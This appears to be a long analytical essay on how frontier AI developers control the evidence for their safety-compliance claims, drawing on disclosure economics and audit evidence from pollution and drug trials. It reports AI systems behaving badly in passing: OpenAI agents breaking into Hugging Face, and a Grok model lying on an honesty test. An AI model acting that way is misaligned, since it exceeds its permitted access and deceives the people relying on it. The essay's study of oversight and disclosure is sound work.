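# When the evaluated AI developer also controls the evidence of its own compliance

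## What a safety-compliance claim is and who holds the evidence for it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, have promised governments and the public that they will test their systems for dangerous abilities, publish the results, and hold back any system they cannot make safe enough. A *compliance claim* is a developer's statement that it has done what such a promise, its own policy or a law requires. Most of the evidence behind these claims is *self-report*, meaning evidence that the developer produced about itself and chose to release.

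Most safety-compliance claims involve two kinds of document. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A *system card* is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. Roughly, the developer uses the system card to claim that it has kept the promises in its framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed such frameworks in 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), it counted twelve companies that had one.

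### What it takes to believe one claim

Suppose a system card contains this sentence: "We tested this model for biological-weapons assistance and it stayed below our threshold."

The threshold is the level of ability at which a company's framework calls for stronger safeguards. Companies set it differently, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. As METR's compilation shows, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices with some relevant technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could manage with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. G42, an Emirati company, considers whether a person with only introductory biology could develop a weapon. Meta considers whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

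The tests also vary. In some, biology experts write questions and compare the model's long answers with those of other experts. In others, called uplift trials, researchers measure how much a model helps novices with a task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran uplift trials, measured how well the model automated acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open-source set of biology problems.

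A reader who believes the sentence in the system card therefore believes all of the following:

1. The threshold sits in a sensible place, so that a model below it really does add little risk.
2. The tests measure the ability in question. Answering exam questions about pathogens differs from coaching a beginner through laboratory work.
3. The testers got the model's best performance out of it. If they prompt it carelessly, or leave its habit of refusing switched on, they will record a weaker model than a determined attacker would meet. METR found a stated intention to avoid such underestimates in seven of the twelve frameworks.
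4. The company tested the model it released, or one very like it.
5. It did so early enough for a bad result to change the decision.
6. It reported all the relevant results, including any close to the line.
7. Whoever turned a pile of mixed results into the word "below" judged them fairly.
8. Nobody moved the threshold after seeing the scores.

Even the fourth item has caused trouble, though it sounds like a formality. In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, asked Google about new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied.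 A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own document. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher infers from the timing that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, but only Google's records could show whether it had.

The seventh item involves money. A *conflict of interest* exists when whoever judges or reports something gains from a particular answer. A developer has one when it decides whether its own product has crossed a line that would delay its sale. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, has said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, but outsiders have little means of checking this.

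### Where the promises come from

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, and report publicly what their models could and could not do. They also promised to guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

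Sixteen companies went further in May 2024 by agreeing to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Besides repeating much of the 2023 list, they promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and explain how it had chosen them. It would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. The wording on outside checking is much looser. The signatories agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing whether they follow their frameworks, so a company could keep that promise by explaining that no outsiders take part.

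Four more companies joined later. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks that followed set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. xAI published a draft that was largely placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version that August, six months past the deadline, by Gallagher's account. California and New York have since made it a legal requirement to publish and follow a framework.

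The most recent set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here is simply President Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

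- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, and that keep it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs

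The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism among the announcements (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee.

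### Five powers over the evidence

A developer may control the evidence for a compliance claim in five separate ways. It may set the standard, run the test, choose which results to report, decide when to publish them, and decide who else can examine the evidence.

A developer that sets its own standard can also interpret and rewrite it. xAI's framework of August 2025 had an unusually clear rule against releasing any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a public honesty test. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the rule did not apply to a model built for coding. Anthropic rewrote its standard in February 2026, dropping its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher contrasts this with accounting, where a separate board overseen by a federal regulator, rather than the listed companies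 themselves, writes the rules. Two arguments for letting developers set the standard are that they understand their systems best and that the technology changes faster than legislators can write technical rules. Gallagher grants part of this case. The policy writer Dean Ball has defended California's law on the second ground, treating its lack of prescription as a strength.

Whoever runs a test chooses the questions, the version of the model and how much effort to put in. A developer can hand some of this work to an *outside evaluator*, a separate organisation that tests a model or reviews the developer's practices. Governments can do it too. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up a federal review of frontier models before release, which is voluntary for developers.

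A developer that chooses which results to release can practice *selective disclosure*, releasing some of the relevant evidence and withholding the rest, so that true statements can mislead. Timing has a similar effect, because a result released after a launch comes too late to inform decisions about it. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three writers who argue for stronger whistleblower protection, says OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. It adds that OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

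The last power is control of access to both models and staff. Altman said in September that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. Soon after the accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including one who had been a point of contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information, and they deny having dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Whichever account is right, OpenAI decided which of its staff could speak to its evaluators.

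A developer can give up one of these powers and keep the other four. When Anthropic scored a model on LAB-Bench, it used questions that anyone can inspect, but it still ran the test itself and decided what to publish. The White House accord is a larger example, in which the six companies hire auditors to judge whether their controls work. An *audit* is an outside check of a developer's claims against a stated standard, using non-public information. The standards remain internal and are not due until a month after the auditor arrives. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the accord's four layers requires anyone to publish them. The companies also have not agreed on a date by which the auditors must finish.

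The companies also choose the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could fulfil the same commitment with checks of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the gap is also clear from the list of layers.

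Gallagher raises a harder problem, which is that an honest and independent audit could still reveal very little about danger. To comply with the California law, Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor who checked Anthropic against that document would probably report full compliance.

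### False, selective and untestable claims

A compliance claim can be unreliable in different ways. The simplest is that it is false, as when the company says it ran the biological test but did not, or reports in the model card that the model stayed below a threshold it actually crossed. A false claim is risky for the company because someone inside knows the truth and there are usually records.

A selective claim can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a developer runs five tests, four come back reassuring, and the system card describes only those four. A reader who checked every statement in the card would find no errors, and would need a list of all the tests the developer ran to notice the omission. An outside report can mislead in the same way. Desai describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope, tests honestly within it and issues a favourable report, which customers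 then take as an endorsement of the whole system.

Other claims may be true, but outsiders cannot check them. When the Midas Project pressed Google about Deep Think, the spokesperson added that the company had done further evaluations which "confirm that the model was safe to launch". The statement, as Gallagher quotes it, contains no test name, score or threshold, so an outsider cannot repeat the evaluations or compare the results with a standard. By contrast, xAI's rule about lying named a public test and set a limit of 50, so anyone could see that 71.9 exceeded it. Because xAI's promise was more exact, its embarrassment was more obvious, which gives every developer a reason to prefer vague promises.

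Some disputes fit none of these descriptions because the facts are public and the disagreement is about what the rule means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "High" in cybersecurity. Gallagher reads OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards for that class against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the requirement applied only to models that can also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to evaluate. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. No independent body existed to rule on the dispute before the model shipped.

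### When secrecy is reasonable

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this evidence to themselves. A serious test of biological-weapons assistance contains the questions an attacker would ask, along with the correct answers. Publishing it would do some of the harm the test is meant to prevent. It would also spoil the test, since later models might be trained on the questions and score well from memory.

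Security details raise a similar difficulty, because a full account of how a company guards its model weights, or how its filters recognise dangerous requests, would help people bypass those protections. If a model has found a flaw in someone else's software, it is fair to delay publication so that the owner has time to fix it. Companies also have ordinary trade secrets to keep from rivals, such as training methods and unreleased products.

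The Seoul signatories included these reasons in their commitment. They promised public transparency except where it would increase risk, or would give away more of their commercial secrets than the benefit to society justified. They also agreed to give trusted actors, such as their home governments, the details they could not publish, "as appropriate". Under this wording, the company itself weighs its commercial secrets against the benefit to society and decides what is appropriate, so the conflict of interest that affects the test results also affects the decision to withhold them.

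These reasons can justify withholding the content of a test, but seldom the fact that it took place. A company that withholds every question can still publish how many tests it ran, which version of the model it tested, when it ran them, who helped, and whether any result exceeded the threshold.

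## What theories of disclosure predict when the reporter is also the one judged

When a developer leaves a test result out of a system card, readers have to decide what to infer from the omission. Economists have studied a similar problem since around 1980, usually with a seller who knows how good a product is and a buyer who does not. They first found that, under certain conditions, the seller discloses everything, including the bad news, even if no law requires it. In much of the later work, they study which of those conditions fail in practice and what sellers then hide.

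### Why silence can force disclosure

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or something vague such as "at least six", but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" reasons that a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more, so the box must hold exactly six. By the same reasoning, buyers conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

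Economists call this *unravelling*, because the best sellers in any silent group gain by disclosing, and once they do, the next best gain by disclosing too. Suppose each AI model has a true safety score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If no developer published a score, readers would assume the average, 0.5, so developers with scores above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Every silent developer would then have a score below 0.5, and readers would lower their estimate for silence to 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 would now publish, the estimate would fall to 0.125, and so on until only a developer with a score of zero had nothing to gain. Jiang (2023), in *BA 932 Session 5 Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding*, works through the same numbers for a manager selling a company.

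Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version for a salesman with any number of pieces of data. The buyer suspects that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters. Grossman asked what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying, and under these assumptions it would add nothing.

### Where AI developers depart from the assumptions

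In Grossman's model, the seller makes only claims that a third party can check afterwards at no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world cannot be checked, because "best" is too vague. AI developers make both kinds of claim. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but Google's assurance that Deep Think was "safe to launch" is vague in the same way as the doctor's claim.

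Where quality is hard to verify, Grossman suggests a warranty. The seller promises to pay if something easy to observe goes wrong, such as a car breaking down, and buyers grow suspicious of any seller who offers less than full cover. An AI developer could offer a similar warranty for ordinary failures, but not for the worst outcomes that safety frameworks address, because no company could pay for them.

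The argument also requires the audience to know that the evidence exists. Milgrom notes that the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." This assumption fails for AI developers because outsiders rarely know how many tests a company ran, so they cannot tell a withheld result from a test that was never run.

Disclosure must also be free. If publishing costs a developer an amount c, measured on the same scale as the safety score, a developer with score x gets x − c by publishing. If every developer below some cut-off stays silent, readers assume that a silent developer's score is half the cut-off. A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so x − c = x/2, which gives x = 2c. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps the bottom fifth of developers silent. For AI companies, the cost can include revealing trade secrets or details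 that would help an attacker.

A developer may also withhold a warning because publishing it could prompt rivals to speed up. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability and chooses whether to publish a warning. The warning helps defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory is ahead, because more advanced projects produce more dangerous findings. The competitor may then speed up, which does the most harm to a laboratory with a valuable lead. In one numerical example, advanced laboratories publish 18% of their dangerous findings and less advanced ones publish 28%, and the competitor speeds up after 61% of warnings. Larger rewards for publishing lead to more warnings but also to more racing, which past a certain point adds more accident risk than the warnings remove. When laboratories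 can also warn defenders confidentially, the competitor speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates from real laboratories.

Another difference, which gets less attention, is who bears the harm. Grossman's buyer takes the apples home, and so pays less for a box that might be empty. A business that buys a coding assistant has little reason to pay less because the developer said nothing about biological weapons, since the harm would fall mostly on strangers. Governments and the public have a reason to care but don't set the price, so they have to penalize silence in some other way, such as through law or public criticism.

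### When nobody knows whether the evidence exists

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would cost their firms nothing to release. One of Dye's answers is that investors are unsure whether a manager has any information. A manager who has none cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for an uninformed one.

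The safety scores show how much this shelters. Let q be the probability that a developer has evidence of its model's score. Developers with evidence publish if the score is above some threshold x* and otherwise stay silent. Readers who meet silence are therefore looking at a mixture:

- developers with no evidence, who make up a share 1 − q of all developers and have an average score of 1/2
- developers hiding a bad score, who make up a share q·x* and have an average score of x*/2

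The average over this mixture is what readers assume about a silent developer. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so that average must equal x*:

[(1 − q)/2 + q·x*²/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q·x*] = x*

Multiplying out gives q·x*² + 2(1 − q)·x* − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

x* = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

| Chance that the developer has evidence (q) | Developer stays silent below (x*) | Share of silent developers who are hiding a result |
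|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

If the probability that a developer has a score to report is q = 0.5, readers will assume that a developer hiding a score of 0.3 would have scored 0.41. They are right to assume this given what they know, because most silent developers have nothing to report. At q = 0.9, a developer with a score of 0.3 does better to publish it.

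A duty to test raises q, and a duty to log tests makes it harder to pretend that no result exists. Both make silence more informative, even if the results stay confidential. The duties have to be public, because the threshold depends on what readers believe. A company that tests every model while readers think it tests half of them can still withhold any result below 0.41. Ding makes a similar recommendation for different reasons, proposing that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold confidential, mandatory logs and compare them with what laboratories publish. Ding also warns that mandates may change which tests companies run. A duty to publish results, without a duty to test, would give a developer that expects bad results a reason not to test.

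In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith suggests that Dye's approach may suit drug companies, whose trials produce checkable results at times outsiders cannot predict. Where a firm clearly has the information, Smith thinks the cost of disclosure is a more likely explanation for silence. AI safety testing has looked more like the drug trials, but a legal duty to test would give outsiders more reason to think a developer has results. They could then reasonably ask a silent developer what disclosure would have cost.

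Bad news from another source can also lead a developer to publish a result it was hiding. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended Dye's model to cover this in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Suppose that q is 0.5, the developer is hiding a score of 0.3, and an outside investigation shows that the true score is below 0.5. Readers now assume a lower score when the developer is silent, so the threshold for publishing falls from 0.41 to 0.21. The developer then publishes its 0.3 to show that the score is better than readers assume. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, which came after Hugging Face had announced it, fits this pattern. But OpenAI may also have still been investigating, and the timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

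### Hidden selection among several tests

Dye's developer has one result or none. A real developer may have dozens and can choose among them.

Milgrom considered a buyer who has time to look at only some of the salesman's data. The salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. This buyer knows how many items there are. Milgrom mentioned the case in which nobody can verify the number but did not explore it. Readers of a system card are usually in that position.

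If safe models pass a test 90% of the time and unsafe models pass it 20% of the time, a pass is 4.5 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. By Bayes' rule, a pass therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 4.5. A reader who initially gave the model a 50% chance of being safe should raise that to 82%.

Suppose the developer instead runs the test five times, independently, and reports only the best result. A safe model almost always passes at least once. An unsafe model fails all five runs with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so it passes at least once 67% of the time. The reported pass therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only about 1.5, and a reader who gave that a 50% probability should raise it to about 60%.

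| Runs, with only the best reported | Safe model shows a pass | Unsafe model shows a pass | Odds of safety multiplied by | Probability of safety, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 2.8 | 73% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 67% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 89% | 1.1 | 53% |

"The model passed" is true in every row, but the reader would learn far more from the full results. Five passes out of five would multiply the odds that the model is safe by more than 1,800, while one pass out of five would divide them by about 900.

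The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Repeating an identical test on the same model will often give the same answer, so the loss of information would be smaller. But a developer can make the runs closer to independent by changing the prompts, the grading method or the version of the model, or by entering several private versions on a public leaderboard and publishing one score. A team can also select results in this way without intending to deceive, if it finds and fixes a plausible fault in the test after each failure and stops at the first pass.

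### When confessing to a breach is worthwhile

So far the developer has been deciding whether to publish a result that readers will judge. Admitting to a broken rule is different, because an authority can attach a penalty to the admission and a larger one to concealment. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, give the condition under which a party that cares only about its expected costs will confess:

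r ≤ p × s

Here r is the penalty for confessing, p is the chance of the authority catching a party that stays silent, and s is the full penalty for being caught. If the full penalty is $10 million and the chance of detection is 20%, confessing is worthwhile only if the penalty for it is $2 million or less. If the authority's examination wrongly clears guilty parties 30% of the time, the limit drops to $1.4 million.

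An authority that sets r equal to p × s deters violations as well as before, because a violator expects to pay the same amount either way. It also saves the expense of examining those who confess. The discount should shrink as evidence accumulates. Once the chance of detection has risen to 90%, the penalty for confessing can be $9 million. But the authority has to keep inspecting those who stay silent, because if p were zero, no party would accept any penalty for confessing.

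In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority chooses p, the probability of detecting a breach. An AI developer has some influence over p because it keeps the test records and decides what outside evaluators can see. A company that makes its breaches harder to detect has less reason to confess them, whatever the legal fine. Detection becomes more likely when staff can safely report breaches.

Whether a developer confesses also depends on what confessing would cost it apart from the penalty. Suppose that in the $10 million example, either confession or detection would also delay a product launch, costing the developer $5 million. Silence then costs 20% of $15 million, or $3 million on average, while confession costs at least $5 million even if the authority waives the penalty. Leniency alone therefore cannot make confessing cheaper than silence, so the authority has to raise the chance of detection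 or the full penalty.

Kaplow and Shavell offer several reasons why real violators often keep quiet. The discount may be too small, or the violator may underestimate the risk of detection or know that it is low. Some do not realise that they have broken a rule, like a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is on the regulated list. A developer that has not tested a model for a dangerous capability could be in the same position.

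### Reputation, naive readers and ambiguous results

These predictions may be too pessimistic about companies that expect to deal with the same audience again. Grossman left out repeat dealings to make the case for concealment as strong as possible, but AI developers release new models several times a year. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, citing Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that voluntary-disclosure models could not explain how often managers forecast bad news. Smith's possible explanations include that managers want to seem forthcoming and that they fear being sued for disclosing late.

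Reputation probably makes developers more candid than the thresholds above imply, but it can punish concealment only if someone eventually finds out. If the hidden results never surface, an honest developer has the same public record as a secretive one, or a worse one because it admitted its failures. The trade-off resembles Kaplow and Shavell's condition, with lost trust in place of the fine, and depends just as heavily on the chance of detection. Reputation should therefore work better for faults that users will run into within weeks than for a missed safety test on a danger that may never materialise.

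Unravelling also requires readers to be sceptical of silence. If they all treated it as uninformative, any developer with a score below 0.5 could stay silent and have readers assume 0.5.

Readers can also be naive about what a developer does publish. Jiang describes a 1994 model by Shin in which a manager reports all the good results and suppresses the bad ones. Suppose there are six equally likely levels of safety, with a test for each, and a developer has a 50% chance of holding the result of any given test. It announces that its model is "at least level 3". A naive reader, who thinks the developer has reported everything it knows, considers levels 3 to 6 equally likely and expects 4.5 on average. A sceptical reader reasons that a developer with a level 5 or 6 model would probably have a pass on a higher test to report, and expects 3.7. If the developer has a 90% chance of holding each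 result, the sceptic's estimate falls to 3.1, barely above the announced level.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how people handle missing information about AI. Participants made decisions such as judging whether a hotel review was deceptive, and could delegate each one to an AI system chosen from a pool of ten, some of them poor. With no information about quality, participants relied on AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. When they could see each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, they avoided poor systems at high rates, though less successfully as poor systems became more common. Even with full information, they delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. This suggests that partial disclosure helps and that ordinary users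 are far from ideal reasoners. The experiment does not test unravelling directly, because the experimenters decided what participants saw, so participants could not infer a seller's motives from missing information.

Regulators, journalists and rival companies may read a system card more sceptically than ordinary users do, but they still face the last difficulty, which is that audiences may not agree on whether a result is good or bad. In Grossman's example everyone prefers more apples, whereas a high score on a test of hacking ability is bad news for a regulator worried about misuse and good news for an investor. Ding recounts that when Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, Altman described the presentation as "fear-based marketing". If audiences disagree about which results are bad, they will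 also disagree about what a silent developer is likely to be hiding.

A test may also separate safe models from unsafe ones so poorly that readers learn little from its results, even when the developer is completely honest. Suppose safe models still pass 90% of the time but unsafe ones pass 70% of the time, perhaps because the testers did not get the best performance out of them. A single pass, honestly reported, then multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.3, less than the 1.5 from the better test when the developer hides four of its five runs. Readers could use a log of every run to check that the developer had hidden nothing, but they would still need a test that unsafe models usually fail.

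## Experiments and records from industries where firms choose or pay their checkers

Theory predicts that firms will hide bad results when outsiders cannot tell which results exist, but it does not predict how often they will. In three other industries, researchers could compare what firms or their auditors reported with measurements or records that the firms did not control.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

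In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times, samples air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards look strict on paper, since no audit firm may serve a plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

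Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when plants no longer choose or pay their auditors. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants had all told them that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants under the usual system paid about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost roughly $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

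The sample was all 473 plants subject to the rule in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the new system worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
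- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew this might happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

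Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. If plants had been controlling their emissions to stay just within the limit, the colleges would have found the same cluster. Auditors also reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, perhaps because inventing a reading just under the limit cost less than documenting a very low one.

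Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported compliance less often at plants in the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not fully explain the improvement.

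About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread around their average). The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. Part of the gap is due to a few plants with extreme readings under the old system, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

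The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over.

### Which parts of the new system worked

The researchers assigned plants to the new system at random, so they could attribute the improvement to the package as a whole, but not to any single part, because every plant in the new system got randomly assigned auditors, central payment, repeat measurements and pay for accuracy. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and some parts would probably fail on their own. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, an auditor known for leniency would still get more work. If nobody repeated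 the readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

The evidence about accuracy bonuses, which began a year after the rest of the new system, is weaker. Reported pollution had been falling at plants in the new system, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started. Plants under the old system showed no such jump. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonuses, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

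A proposal to pay AI auditors from a shared fund, without random assignment or repeat tests, goes beyond what the Gujarat experiment showed.

The same conflict of interest arises when AI developers hire their own evaluators, because they too can drop a strict one. The Gujarat results show that the same audit firm can report differently under different terms. The suspicious audit prices also suggest checking whether the fee and time an AI evaluator received would have covered the tests in its report.

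The repeat measurements would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges used the same equipment and procedures, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence that something was wrong. Two AI evaluators could honestly disagree about whether a model gives a novice "meaningful help" with a weapon, so a scheme that paid them for accuracy would have no agreed answer to check theirs against. The scheme could work for narrower questions, such as whether a released model gets the reported score on a fixed set of questions.

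Random assignment is also harder with few firms. Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. If the six companies in the White House accord took part in a similar experiment, each group would have three, and one unusual company could decide the result. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's books is costly. This would suit AI better than yearly rotation because an evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems. They note that auditors in a concentrated market have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but doubt that this is enough without a regulator.

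Even honest AI audits might change little without penalties, and the accord sets no penalty for a bad report. In Gujarat, honest reports reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them.

### Antidepressant trials that journals did not report

The Gujarat auditors appear to have invented many of their readings. Genuine results can also mislead readers if the failures are never published. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured how misleading the published results were for 12 antidepressants that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1987 and 2004.

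A company seeking approval for a drug must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application and state in advance how it will measure success. It then submits the results and the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians analyse themselves. The FDA therefore had a record of 74 antidepressant trials, with 12,564 patients, and its own judgement of each trial. Turner and colleagues searched the medical literature for all 74 and wrote to the manufacturers about any they could not find.

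| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. Unpublished trials account for much of the difference, but journal articles also presented 11 trials that the FDA had not judged positive as if they had succeeded. In all 11, the drug had missed the target that the company set in advance, and the article highlighted a different, favourable result. Nine of those articles left out the original target.

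The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did. Each drug still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials.

Unravelling depends on people assuming the worst about results they are not shown. A doctor who knew that a trial existed but could not find it in print would have been right to assume the worst, because the FDA had judged only one of the 23 unpublished trials positive. But most doctors had no list of trials, so they did not know that any were missing, and no statistical test can reliably detect missing studies from the published ones alone.

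Turner and colleagues could make the comparison because the FDA held the full set. The FDA's website had its reviews of the four newer drugs, but for the eight older ones the researchers relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. For years, doctors had read only a partial record while the FDA held the full one. Even if a confidential register of AI tests helped a regulator, it could also leave the public with only a partial record.

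The comparison has some limits. Turner and colleagues left out articles that combined several trials, so they probably counted some published trials as unpublished. They could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies or journals had rejected them. They also looked only at whether the drugs worked, not at side effects.

System cards can have both problems in the table, and no journal editor shares responsibility for them. A register would help with both if developers had to state in advance which result would count as a failure.

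Drug trials are easier to register than AI tests, however, because they recruit patients, follow a written plan and come to an end. An AI developer can rerun a test many times in an afternoon, on versions of a model that it never releases. Listing every run would make the register enormous, but listing only the official tests would let the developer practise until it expected to pass. A regulator would therefore have to decide where development ends and the official test begins. The FDA's rule has a similar boundary, since it covers the trials that a company intends to use for approval.

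### Volkswagen's laboratory results

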